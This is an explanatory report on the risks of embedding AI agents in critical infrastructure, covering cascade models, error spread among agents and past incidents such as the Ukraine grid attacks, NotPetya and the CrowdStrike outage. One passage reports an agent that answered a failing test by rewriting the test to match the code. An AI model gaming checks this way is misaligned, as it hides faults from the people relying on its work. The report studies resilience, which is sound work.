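Some countries rely mostly on data centres abroad, which can be an advantage in war because an enemy cannot bomb those sites without attacking another country. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let the government move its data to foreign clouds. But this arrangement depends on cables and on the goodwill of the supplier and its government. Kahn reports that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Traffic can often take another route, but more slowly and with less capacity.

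### The grid and the data centres

An enemy that cannot reach a data centre can attack its power supply. Data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators, typically with fuel for a day or more, after which they depend on deliveries. They used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, but around 22 per cent of Ireland's, according to its Central Statistics Office.

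Attacks on the power supply also hurt countries that have not adopted agents. Clerks cannot work in a blackout either, and an agent in a data centre with generators may keep running longer than they can. Heavy use of agents adds to the damage mainly during a long shortage, when the government has to ration electricity among data centres, hospitals, water pumps and homes. If ministries have lost their manual procedures, switching off the data centres also stops the ministries' work.

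Data centres can disturb the grid in turn. In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused brief dips in voltage. About 60 data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Voltage then rose, and operators had to act to bring it back down, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Nobody lost power, but an attacker could try to trigger the same reaction, and the effect would grow as data centres expand.

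Grid operators are also starting to use AI, which could make the grid depend on data centres that themselves depend on the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other American states, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on AI tools to speed up the connection of new power plants. A failure of those tools would delay new plants but would not cut off power. But if an AI system balanced supply and demand minute by minute from a data centre on the same grid, a long power cut could disable the system that operators needed to restore power. How far such a failure spreads depends on how strongly the grid and the data centre rely on each other. An operator can avoid this mutual dependence by running its control software on its own machines, with its own generator, beside the people who would take over if the software stopped.

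## How failures spread between sectors

When a power grid and a data centre depend on each other, a failure in either can spread to the other and back. Engineers call this a cascade, meaning a failure that spreads because one system depends on another that has failed. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail for the same reason without affecting one another. In an escalating failure, one disruption makes an unrelated one worse. If a storm brings down power lines while the agents that schedule repair crews are offline for some other reason, the blackout lasts longer.

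### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the connections between infrastructures into four kinds:

- Physical: each system needs goods that the other produces or moves. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to bring coal, and the railway needs electricity.
- Cyber: a system needs information that arrives over a network, as a grid's control software does.
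- Geographic: systems stand close together, so one event can damage both. Their example is a power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge.
- Logical: the systems affect each other in some other way, usually through human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the roads fill up.

Geographic interdependence leads to common-cause failures. If a power line and a communications cable run under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, but a fault in the power line has no effect on the cable. The other three types of interdependence (physical, cyber and logical) can produce cascades, in which a failure in one sector causes a failure in another.

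Embedding agents adds cyber links between sectors and may also change logical ones. If fuel buyers at a hundred firms read about a pipeline fault, some order extra fuel that afternoon, some wait and some miss the news. If agents do the buying, all hundred firms may order within a minute and turn a small shortage into a large one. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, wrote that analysts had treated logical links as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely included them in assessments. Most tools at the time covered only physical, cyber and geographic links, and only the first step of a cascade. A government that used such tools to map its dependence on agents would probably miss the risk of many agents ordering fuel at once.

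### Adding up lost output

The inoperability input-output model, which the systems engineers Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang published in 2001, estimates how much output each sector loses when one of them fails. It adapts a much older model by the economist Wassily Leontief, in which each sector's output goes partly to other sectors and partly to final customers. The equation is

q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists the share of normal output that each sector loses, c\* lists the losses that the disruption causes directly, and A\* is a table of dependence. An entry of 0.3 in the row for finance and the column for power means that finance loses 0.3 per cent of its output for every 1 per cent that power loses. Since q appears on both sides, the equation includes every later round of losses. Solving it gives

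q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Suppose a fault costs cloud and AI services 20 per cent of their output. They depend on power at 0.6, and power depends on them at 0.1. Finance depends on power at 0.3 and on cloud and AI services at 0.5. Then:

- cloud = 0.6 × power + 0.2
- power = 0.1 × cloud
- finance = 0.3 × power + 0.5 × cloud

Substituting the second line into the first gives cloud = 0.06 × cloud + 0.2, so cloud services lose 0.2 / 0.94, or 21.3 per cent. Power loses 2.1 per cent and finance 11.3 per cent. Feedback through the power grid adds only 1.3 percentage points to the original 20 per cent fault in cloud services.

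Now suppose that grid operators and banks embed agents, which raises power's dependence on cloud and AI services to 0.5 and finance's to 0.8.

| Sector | Direct loss | Final loss before embedding | Final loss after embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI services | 20% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Power | 0% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| Finance | 0% | 11.3% | 27.1% |

The same fault now does much more harm, and finance loses almost as much as the cloud companies. Part of finance's extra loss comes from grid operators embedding agents. If only the grid operators had done so and banks had kept their own dependence at 0.5, finance would still have lost 18.6 per cent. A bank that adopts agents cautiously is therefore still at risk if its electricity supplier adopts them quickly.

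The strength of the feedback depends on the product of the two dependences in the loop, which was 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 before embedding and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 afterwards. The feedback multiplies the direct loss by 1 / (1 − product), which rises slowly at first and then steeply as the product increases. Finance has no effect on the other two sectors in this example, so its dependence increases only its own losses.

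A later version of the model adds time. Santos (2012), in *An Input-Output Framework for Assessing Disaster Impacts on Nashville Metropolitan Region*, applied it to 65 sectors of a city that often suffers tornadoes and floods:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

The term in brackets is the gap between a sector's present loss and the loss that the basic equation implies, and K is the share of the gap that the sector closes in each period. If engineers repair the cloud fault and every sector then closes a fifth of its gap each day, cloud services are still 3.0 per cent short after ten days in the first example and 8.7 per cent short in the second. Each sector's recovery depends on the other's, so stronger links slow recovery as well as deepening the loss. Researchers still use this approach. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, by Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio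 and Zio, for example, combines it with network theory to study a power grid and a water network.

The model's weakness is the source of the numbers in A\*. The original version measured physical dependence, which proved very hard to estimate. Santos and Haimes (2004), in *Modeling the Demand Reduction Input-Output (I-O) Inoperability Due to Terrorism*, instead used published figures on what sectors buy from each other. This made the model practical, but each entry became the share of one sector's output that another sector buys. In this version, a cloud failure hurts power companies because data centres buy less electricity, and the model leaves out the effect of losing grid software. Santos acknowledges that the basic model treats a loss of supply as if customers had been forced to want less.

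Spending is also a poor measure of dependence on agents. A bank might spend 1 per cent of its budget on AI services yet be unable to approve a loan without them. The model overstates losses for any bank with a backup AI model ready, because it assumes that nobody can switch suppliers. It also assumes that losses pass on in proportion to the initial disruption. A data centre with a day's diesel loses nothing in a six-hour blackout but may lose everything in a two-week one, so a single coefficient can't describe both.

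### Two networks that need each other

The input-output model treats each sector as one unit, so it cannot describe a grid breaking into pieces. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one computer for instructions, and each computer needs one station for electricity. Random links join the nodes (stations or computers) within each network, with an average of k links per node. A node works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the largest group of working nodes in its own network.

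Suppose k is 4 and an attack destroys 40 per cent of the power stations, which also stops the computers they supplied. Some surviving stations are now cut off from the main group and shut down, leaving 53 per cent of stations working. The computers supplied by these stations fail too, which splits the computer network further. Computers outside its main group then fail, leaving 43 per cent of computers working. The stations those computers controlled shut down, and so on.

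| Round | Working nodes if the attack destroys 35% | Working nodes if it destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

Five extra points of initial damage are enough to cause total collapse in a system that would otherwise have nearly half survive. In the case that collapses, each round does less damage than the one before for several rounds, so an operator in round 7 might think the worst was over.

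The surviving share m satisfies

m = p(1 − e^(−km))²

where p is the share of nodes left after the attack. A node with k links on average has a chance of e^(−km) of having no link to the surviving group. It needs at least one such link in both networks, which is why the bracket is squared, and it must also have escaped the attack. For a single network the equation is m = p(1 − e^(−km)), without the square.

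The square makes the collapse sudden. When m is very small, the right-hand side of the single-network equation is close to pkm, so a tiny surviving group can sustain itself if pk is more than 1. With two networks, the right-hand side is close to pk²m², which is much smaller than m, so a tiny group always dies out and only a large one can survive.

The pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k, while a single network lasts until p falls below 1/k. With four links per node, destroying about 39 per cent of the nodes collapses the pair, but it takes 75 per cent to collapse a single network. The pair fails abruptly, with about 31 per cent of its nodes still working just before the collapse, whereas a single network shrinks gradually to nothing.

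Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few very well-connected nodes in some networks, lose their usual advantage when two networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs survives random damage well because most failures hit unimportant nodes. In a pair of networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. Large cloud regions are hubs of this kind, although the model pairs nodes at random and cloud owners choose their electricity supplies far more carefully.

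### Weaker links make the collapse gradual

Not all real power stations need a computer. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network. The networks collapsed suddenly when dependence was strong but shrank gradually when it was weak. If every computer needs a power station and both networks have the same average number of links, the switch from gradual to sudden collapse comes when about 21 per cent of the stations need a computer. At that level, with an average of four links per node, an attack would have to destroy about 54 per cent of the stations before the computer network disappeared, compared with 39 per cent if every station needed a computer. About a fifth of the stations would still be working at that point.

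For agents, the equivalent of a station that doesn't need a computer is one with fallback capacity. On this model, a grid operator could hand most of its stations to agents and accept slower manual service during outages, as long as most stations could really run manually. The fallback keeps more stations running and avoids a sudden collapse. A gradual decline gives operators a warning and leaves them some working equipment to repair the rest with.

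The result depends on the shape of the networks, however. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) placed the nodes on square grids and joined each one only to its neighbours. Any amount of dependence between the two grids made the collapse sudden. A single grid fails after losing about 41 per cent of its nodes, and a fully dependent pair after losing about 17 per cent. Real power lines run between nearby places, so they look more like a square grid than a random network. This would make Parshani and colleagues' findings less reassuring if electricity behaved as the model assumes, but it behaves differently.

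### When links absorb shocks

In all these network models, a link between two systems can only pass on failure. Real links are also useful, and some models that account for this give the opposite result.

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a "sandpile" model. Grains of sand, which stand for electrical load, fall on random nodes. A node with more grains than it can hold topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Going from almost no links between two networks to a modest number cut one network's chance of a very large cascade by 70 per cent, because each network could send extra load to the other. Adding more links raised the risk again, because more cascades spread from one network to the other and the whole system carried more load. They also ran the model on two real American power grids connected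 by only eight lines.

The best number of links between two networks depends on which size of cascade their operators most want to avoid. Isolation was best at preventing small cascades, but it made the largest ones more likely. A utility that judges itself by its monthly count of minor incidents would therefore cut too many links. If each operator chooses the number of links that best protects its own network, the cascades that spread through both networks become larger.

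AI suppliers that take on each other's customers in an emergency work in a similar way. Suppose three suppliers can each handle 100 units of work and each has 80. If one fails, the other two have only 40 units of spare capacity between them for its 80 units of work. If they accept all of it, both become overloaded. If they accept only half, the cascade stops, but half of the failed supplier's customers have no agents. A backup contract therefore gives a ministry good protection only if few other customers have one.

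When a power line fails, its power shifts to other routes according to the laws of circuits. The next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away, whereas sand and disease spread from neighbour to neighbour. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested how much this matters, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They added a communication network of similar shape and knocked out 5 per cent of the nodes at random. Once a simulated minute, a control centre read the flows on every line it could still reach and cut supply and demand where this would relieve an overload.

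They tried three versions of the link between the grid and the communication network:

- The communication network has reliable batteries and keeps working in a blackout.
- Parts of the communication network fail when their area loses power, and the control centre can no longer see or steer those places.
- When part of the communication network fails, the generators and customers at that point disconnect immediately.

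In the first two versions, the grid survived better when more of it was connected. The control centre stopped overloads from spreading, and a place that lost contact was simply uncontrolled, as it would have been without a connection. In the third version, more connections made the grid more fragile, as in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. Korkali and colleagues call this version extreme and note that industry standards aim to prevent it.

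Connecting a system to others helps if it can keep running when the connection fails. The concern with agents is that a utility will lose this ability by letting its manual procedures lapse. A grid that could run through a lost connection when it installed agents could gradually lose that ability without any change in equipment, as the engineers who used to run the disconnected parts leave.

Korkali and colleagues also assume that a control centre sends either good instructions or none. An intruder who has taken over an agent can send harmful instructions everywhere the agent reaches, so the extra connections help the intruder. Their finding that more coupling reduces risk holds for accidents and physical damage but is much weaker for hacking.

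An attacker who damages equipment has to know which pieces matter, and a map of the connections alone is a poor guide. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US power grid and compared the size of each blackout with the share of generators that nodes could no longer reach on the map. The correlation was only 0.477, and 0.21 for random failures. Many events that cut off less than a tenth of the generators on the map produced very large blackouts.

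Knocking out ten nodes at random caused an average blackout of 20 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the ten that carried the most power. A rival with data on power flows could therefore do more than three times as much damage as random failures would, while one with only a map of the grid might waste part of its effort. Defenders would also protect different substations depending on whether they used power flows or the map. For AI agents, the equivalent of power flow would be the amount and urgency of the work passing through each one. Government inventories usually produce a diagram of which systems connect to which, and it leaves out that information.

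### What the models would need to describe agents

Applying these models to agents first requires deciding what counts as a node. It could be a single agent, an office that runs fifty of them, or an AI model that a thousand offices use. Buldyrev and colleagues give every node one partner, but a shared AI model is linked to all its users. One-to-one pairing also leaves out the way a service can need several things together, such as an AI model, a cloud account and a database, and fail if any one of them fails.

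Agents hand work to each other, which resembles the links within a network. They also need electricity and chips, and the grid may need agents, which resembles the dependence between networks. Links between agents usually matter less than they do in the model, where everything outside the main group stops. A computer that has lost contact with the control centre may be useless, but a claims agent that has lost contact with most other agents can often finish the cases it already has. The model's sudden collapse depends on that rule, so it probably exaggerates how fragile ordinary offices are.

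Nobody appears to have measured the models' inputs for any country. These include the average number of connections per agent, the share of power stations or banks that cannot work without agents, and the share of output that each sector would lose. The results are very sensitive to them. In the network model, an attack must remove 39 per cent of nodes to destroy a fully dependent pair of networks if the average node has four links, but only 18 per cent if it has three.

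The numbers in these models also change as agents spread. Maps of pipes and cables leave out some links that Thapa and colleagues describe, such as shared data and automatic systems that act in step. The models are therefore better for comparing two designs of the same system than for predicting how much a country would lose, and governments should not rely on their thresholds as safety margins.

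### Errors that pass from agent to agent

The failures described so far spread through the loss of something, such as power or output. An agent can also pass on errors, which the receiving office is slower to notice than a loss.

People sometimes question a strange figure they are given. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that AI agents typically don't, and treat another agent's output as a sound basis for their own work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents often lose track of what the whole system is for, so errors spread unchecked. Both are frameworks for analysing risk, so they explain how errors could spread this way but do not measure how often they do.

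Checking between agents reduces the number of mistakes that reach the final result. Suppose five agents work in sequence and each makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases. If nobody catches anything, 9.6 per cent of the final results contain a mistake. If each agent after the first catches half of the mistakes it receives, the figure falls to 3.8 per cent, and adding more agents hardly raises it. Without checking, cutting each agent's error rate to 1 per cent would lower the figure from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent.

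Real systems also have loops, in which agents revise work that depends on their own earlier output. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors through any arrangement of agents. In the early stages,

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t)

where s lists each agent's chance of holding the error, β measures how readily an agent accepts an error from another, δ is the rate at which agents recover, and A records who receives work from whom. The error grows if βρ(A) is greater than δ. The quantity ρ(A), called the spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. If every agent receives work from three others, it is 3. In a one-way line it is 0, so an error travels down the line and then dies out.

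With three connections, a β of 0.1 and a δ of 0.2, the error grows by 10 per cent in each round. If agents recover twice as fast, with a δ of 0.4, it shrinks by 10 per cent. The model's results were usually within a few percentage points of the paper's experiments with different arrangements. However, its fitted recovery rate can be close to zero, in which case almost any loop lets an error grow.

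Fewer connections between agents slow the spread of errors but also keep useful information from reaching the agents that need it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a moderately sparse set of connections suppressed errors while preserving useful information. The sandpile result is broadly similar, although it concerns electrical load rather than false statements.

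*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives each fault a fixed chance of spreading from one piece of software to the next, but it also explains why that chance may change, which is a problem for all such models. In one of its episodes, an agent responded to a failing test by changing the test to match the code. This removed the warning that the code might be wrong, so the fault could spread further. A ministry that measured how errors spread among its agents in January might therefore have the wrong figure by June, even if nobody had reconfigured anything. The model still needs calibration on the different kinds of connections and tests in industry.

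### Less time to respond

The basic input-output model and the network model don't specify how long a round takes. It could be seconds or months, and that length determines whether anyone has time to step in. Suppose the error that grows by 10 per cent in each round starts in one agent in a thousand. It reaches a tenth of them after about 48 rounds. That takes 48 minutes if agents pass work on once a minute, but 48 days if clerks pass files on once a day, in which case a weekly audit would probably catch it.

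Agents can also correct problems faster. The control centre in the Polish model prevented blackouts because it could act every minute, faster than any committee. A faster system is more dangerous only if mistakes speed up more than corrections do. That is plausible for agents, because they produce answers in seconds, but confirming that an answer was wrong may require a phone call to a customer or a visit to a substation. A firm might therefore be safer using agents for jobs where sensors show the result immediately, such as balancing electrical load, than for jobs where errors take months to surface, such as approving pensions.

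When the problem is a lost service instead of an error, the time available to stop it from spreading depends mostly on stocks. Suppose an outage stops a medicine distributor's ordering agents for twelve hours. If the pharmacies hold three days of stock, patients are unaffected and the cascade stops at the distributor. If the agents have predicted demand so well that the pharmacies hold only eight hours of stock, the shelves are empty for four hours. The smaller stocks save money until the outage, but they also let a rival start a cascade with a half-day disruption, which the old stocks would have prevented.

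## What past cyberattacks and outages show

The network models use numbers that nobody has measured, so past incidents are a useful check on them. No rival is publicly known to have disabled an essential service that ran on AI agents. But attackers have disabled many ordinary digital systems that people depended on, and others have failed by accident. The relevant facts in each case are what people depended on, how the failure began, how far it spread, what fallback existed, how long recovery took and whether an attacker gained anything politically.

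### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and used them to open circuit breakers, disconnecting substations from the lines they feed. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's security centre (E-ISAC) and the cybersecurity training institute SANS, counts at least 27 substations offline and about 225,000 customers without power. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

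The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They had emailed staff documents that installed malware, stolen passwords and reached the control systems through remote connections that apparently required only a password. They then cut the power themselves, using the same software as the real operators, rather than relying on malware to do it. They also wiped computers, ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, all of which slowed the recovery.

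Automation made this possible. E-ISAC and SANS describe the three companies as particularly interesting targets because someone could open many of their breakers remotely. On an older grid, an attacker would have had to send someone to each substation. But losing the automation would not have caused a blackout. SANS pointed out in an early analysis that many utilities have temporarily lost their control computers without an outage, because the system keeps delivering power until something changes its state.

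Staff went to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and two months later all three companies were still working under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on the national grid as low. But SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. This is an expert judgement rather than a finding, but it is directly relevant to a grid operator that plans to embed agents.

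The second attack hit a single high-voltage substation near Kyiv at 23:53 on 17 December 2016. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption. According to Slowik (2018), a researcher at the security company Dragos, the utility switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in just over an hour.

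This time the attackers seem to have automated the switching. Researchers found malware that could send commands to breakers without a human operator. Dragos concluded that the attackers had used it in Kyiv, but E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated that link only "possibly true" because the utility had not confirmed finding the malware. American prosecutors later made the same link in an indictment of Russian military intelligence officers.

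SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes Slowik's later reassessment that the attack may have had a more ambitious goal. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment when the current gets too high. If operators had then switched the power back on by hand, a surge could have damaged the equipment and extended the outage to months. Errors in the attackers' code prevented this, and other safeguards might have prevented it anyway. But an attacker who expects operators to fall back on manual switching can plan for it, so a well-known fallback also needs protection.

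Russia gained little that anyone can see from either blackout. Nobody publicly attached a demand to them, and Ukraine did not soften its policy.

### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It got in through M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers broke into the small company that made M.E.Doc and hid a backdoor in its software updates. Once NotPetya had infected a computer, it could copy passwords from its memory and use them to reach other computers, including those with the latest security patches. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

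The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odesa. It had not properly divided its global network into separate parts, so the malware reached offices and ports on other continents within minutes, and 17 of its 76 port terminals stopped. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the whole network.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which system. Each could restore itself from the others, but they shared a network and a weakness, so this offered little protection against a failure that hit them all at once. The NotPetya malware wiped every one except a server in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. An employee took that server's data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

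Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Steinberg and colleagues say that full recovery took nearly two months, while the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that business was back to normal after two weeks. The two-month figure probably refers to the computers and the two-week figure to the cargo. During the recovery, employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and kept records on paper.

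Maersk's chairman said that this kept the loss of volume to 20 per cent, and other figures roughly support him. FreightWaves' *Maersk* reports that the company lost 70,000 container units over two weeks, at a time when it carried about 2.7 million a quarter. That is about 17 per cent of the roughly 415,000 units it would have carried in two normal weeks. The total cost of $200 million to $300 million was at most about 3 per cent of one quarter's revenue.

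Maersk's customers had less control over what happened to them. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve study, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly and used a database of supply relationships to find their customers. It estimates that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the $1.8 billion in costs that the eight companies reported. The harm fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers and did not measurably reach the customers' own customers.

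The worldwide cost of NotPetya is usually put at $10 billion. That figure comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to *Wired*, and no breakdown is public. The Federal Reserve study's two figures add up to $9.1 billion, but this doesn't confirm the White House figure, because the study leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms, hospitals and government agencies. Even the costs of single companies are uncertain. The study puts the drug maker Merck's cost at $670 million, while Steinberg and colleagues put it at $870 million. The total was probably at least several billion dollars.

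Some of the harm was not financial. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The same indictment attributes NotPetya and both Ukrainian blackouts to one unit of Russian military intelligence. Russia has denied responsibility for NotPetya, noting that it also infected Russian computers, Fortune (2018) reported. NotPetya's victims included the state-owned energy companies Rosneft and Gazprom.

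The attack imposed costs on Ukraine, so it succeeded if Russia wanted to punish the country for moving towards the West. It did not stop that move, and Ukraine's association agreement with the European Union took full effect two months later. Steinberg and colleagues leave open whether the attack put foreign companies off doing business in Ukraine.

### The CrowdStrike update and the outages of November 2026

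On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed 8.5 million of them, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The effects were much wider than that share suggests, because large organisations with critical services used CrowdStrike. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* lists airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies among those affected.

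CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the company's program and the small files that keep it up to date. The program runs in the core of Windows and starts early so that it can stop malware from loading. The files describe new methods of attack. One type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because earlier files accepted anything in the last field. The new file required a comparison there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

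Had CrowdStrike first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and watched for problems, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive these files. Previously, customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but not these files. Organisations that use AI agents could be caught in the same way if they fix the version of their model but forget that the supplier can still change the filters and tools around it.

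CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not easily download a correction. GeekWire reported that someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. Encrypted machines often needed a recovery key as well. At 15 minutes per machine, an organisation with 4,000 crashed computers and ten technicians would have needed 100 hours of work from each technician. Ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of the computers running CrowdStrike's program were back online.

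Organisations hit by the same CrowdStrike update recovered at very different speeds. Most American airlines were close to normal within two or three days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Many of its computers ran Windows, and its system for assigning crews could not catch up with all the changes. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own technology. China largely escaped, even though its airlines and banks are highly digital, because few Chinese companies use CrowdStrike.

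The CrowdStrike failure was accidental, but NotPetya, which also arrived in a routine software update, was a deliberate attack. An intruder able to send out a file like CrowdStrike's could choose when to do it, perhaps on the first day of a war.

In November 2026, it took some effort to tell accidents from attacks. Between 11 and 17 November, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

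AI may still have played an indirect part. Organisations are hurrying to fix software flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Such outages can happen to an organisation that has never used an agent, so they are a risk of AI progress in general. In a crisis, a government might also mistake a run of accidents for an attack, or dismiss an attack as another accident.

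### Five other attacks

| Case | What people depended on | How it began | How far it spread | Fallback | Recovery | Political gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Websites of banks, newspapers and government | Floods of internet traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial | Much of the country's public internet | Bank branches and phones; banks blocked foreign traffic | Hours for most sites; the attacks lasted three weeks | None; the memorial stayed in its new place |
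| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | Criminals used a stolen password and locked office computers; the company shut the pipeline itself | Petrol shortages in the south-east, which panic buying made worse | Fuel stocks, lorries and ships | Pumping resumed after five days | None sought; a $4.4 million ransom, about half of which officials recovered |
| Viasat, 2022 | Satellite internet, including for Ukraine's armed forces | Attackers wiped modems about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion | Tens of thousands of modems across Europe; 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring | Other phone and internet links; the turbines kept running | Weeks, while Viasat sent out new modems | Perhaps a brief military benefit; Ukraine fought on |
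| Kyivstar, 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers in Ukraine | Intruders, inside for months, wiped thousands of servers | Card payments and some air-raid sirens | SIM cards from rival networks | About eight days | None visible |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | A company that handles 15 billion US medical transactions a year | Criminals used a stolen password on a system with no second identity check | Pharmacies, hospitals and doctors across the country | Paper claims, rival companies and emergency loans | About two weeks for most pharmacies, months for some claims | None sought; a $22 million ransom |

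The malware at Colonial Pipeline hit office computers, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. A company that suspected an intruder had compromised one of its AI agents might also have to shut down operations, probably with less certainty about what the intruder had accessed or changed.

### What the cases have in common

Most of the widespread damage came through suppliers that many organisations shared. M.E.Doc, CrowdStrike, Viasat and Change Healthcare were little known to the public before they failed. A supplier's importance depended less on its market share than on who its customers were and how easily they could replace it. CrowdStrike's software ran on a tiny fraction of the world's computers, and NotPetya did the most harm to customers with few other suppliers. Counting users would therefore do little to help a government find dangerous dependence on AI agents.

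Keeping systems separate seems to have reduced the damage from NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues report that the attack cost the advertising group WPP about $15 million, and that the loss was limited because WPP's systems weren't fully integrated. The loss was about 0.04 per cent of WPP's assets, compared with 0.4 per cent for Maersk. The comparison is rough because an advertising group and a shipping company operate so differently, but it is consistent with Maersk's experience with its undivided network.

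Attacks can also spread beyond their targets. NotPetya reached Pennsylvania hospitals and Russian state companies, and the attack on Viasat affected German wind farms. An attacker that uses the same supplier as its target risks hurting itself, which might discourage some attacks through a shared AI model. A rival that uses different models would have less reason to hold back. The United States and China increasingly use different models, while most other countries use models from one or both.

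Manual operation shortened several of the outages, but it worked best when there was little to do by hand. Ukrainian engineers had to switch at least 27 substations by hand. Change Healthcare handled 15 billion transactions a year, or about 41 million a day, which was too many for clerks to process on paper. Viasat had to replace many of its wiped modems because they could not be repaired manually. Estimating fallback capacity therefore involves checking that a manual procedure exists and counting the actions people would have to take each day.

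In most of these cases, service returned well before the underlying systems were fully repaired. Ukraine had power again within hours and Maersk moved most of its cargo within days, though both needed months to repair their computers. Digital societies have usually been sensitive to attacks without being very vulnerable to them. The exceptions were mainly organisations in the middle of the network and small ones that could not wait to be paid, such as medical practices whose payments stopped when Change Healthcare failed.

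### How far the cases apply to AI agents

Famous incidents are a biased sample because failed attacks rarely become famous, which makes attacks look more effective than they usually are. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) has the same bias because it studies seven "landmark incidents". CISA found that intruders had also entered three other Ukrainian organisations in 2015 without disrupting their operations, but those intrusions are little known. Secrecy may have the opposite effect if governments hide the worst failures of their military systems.

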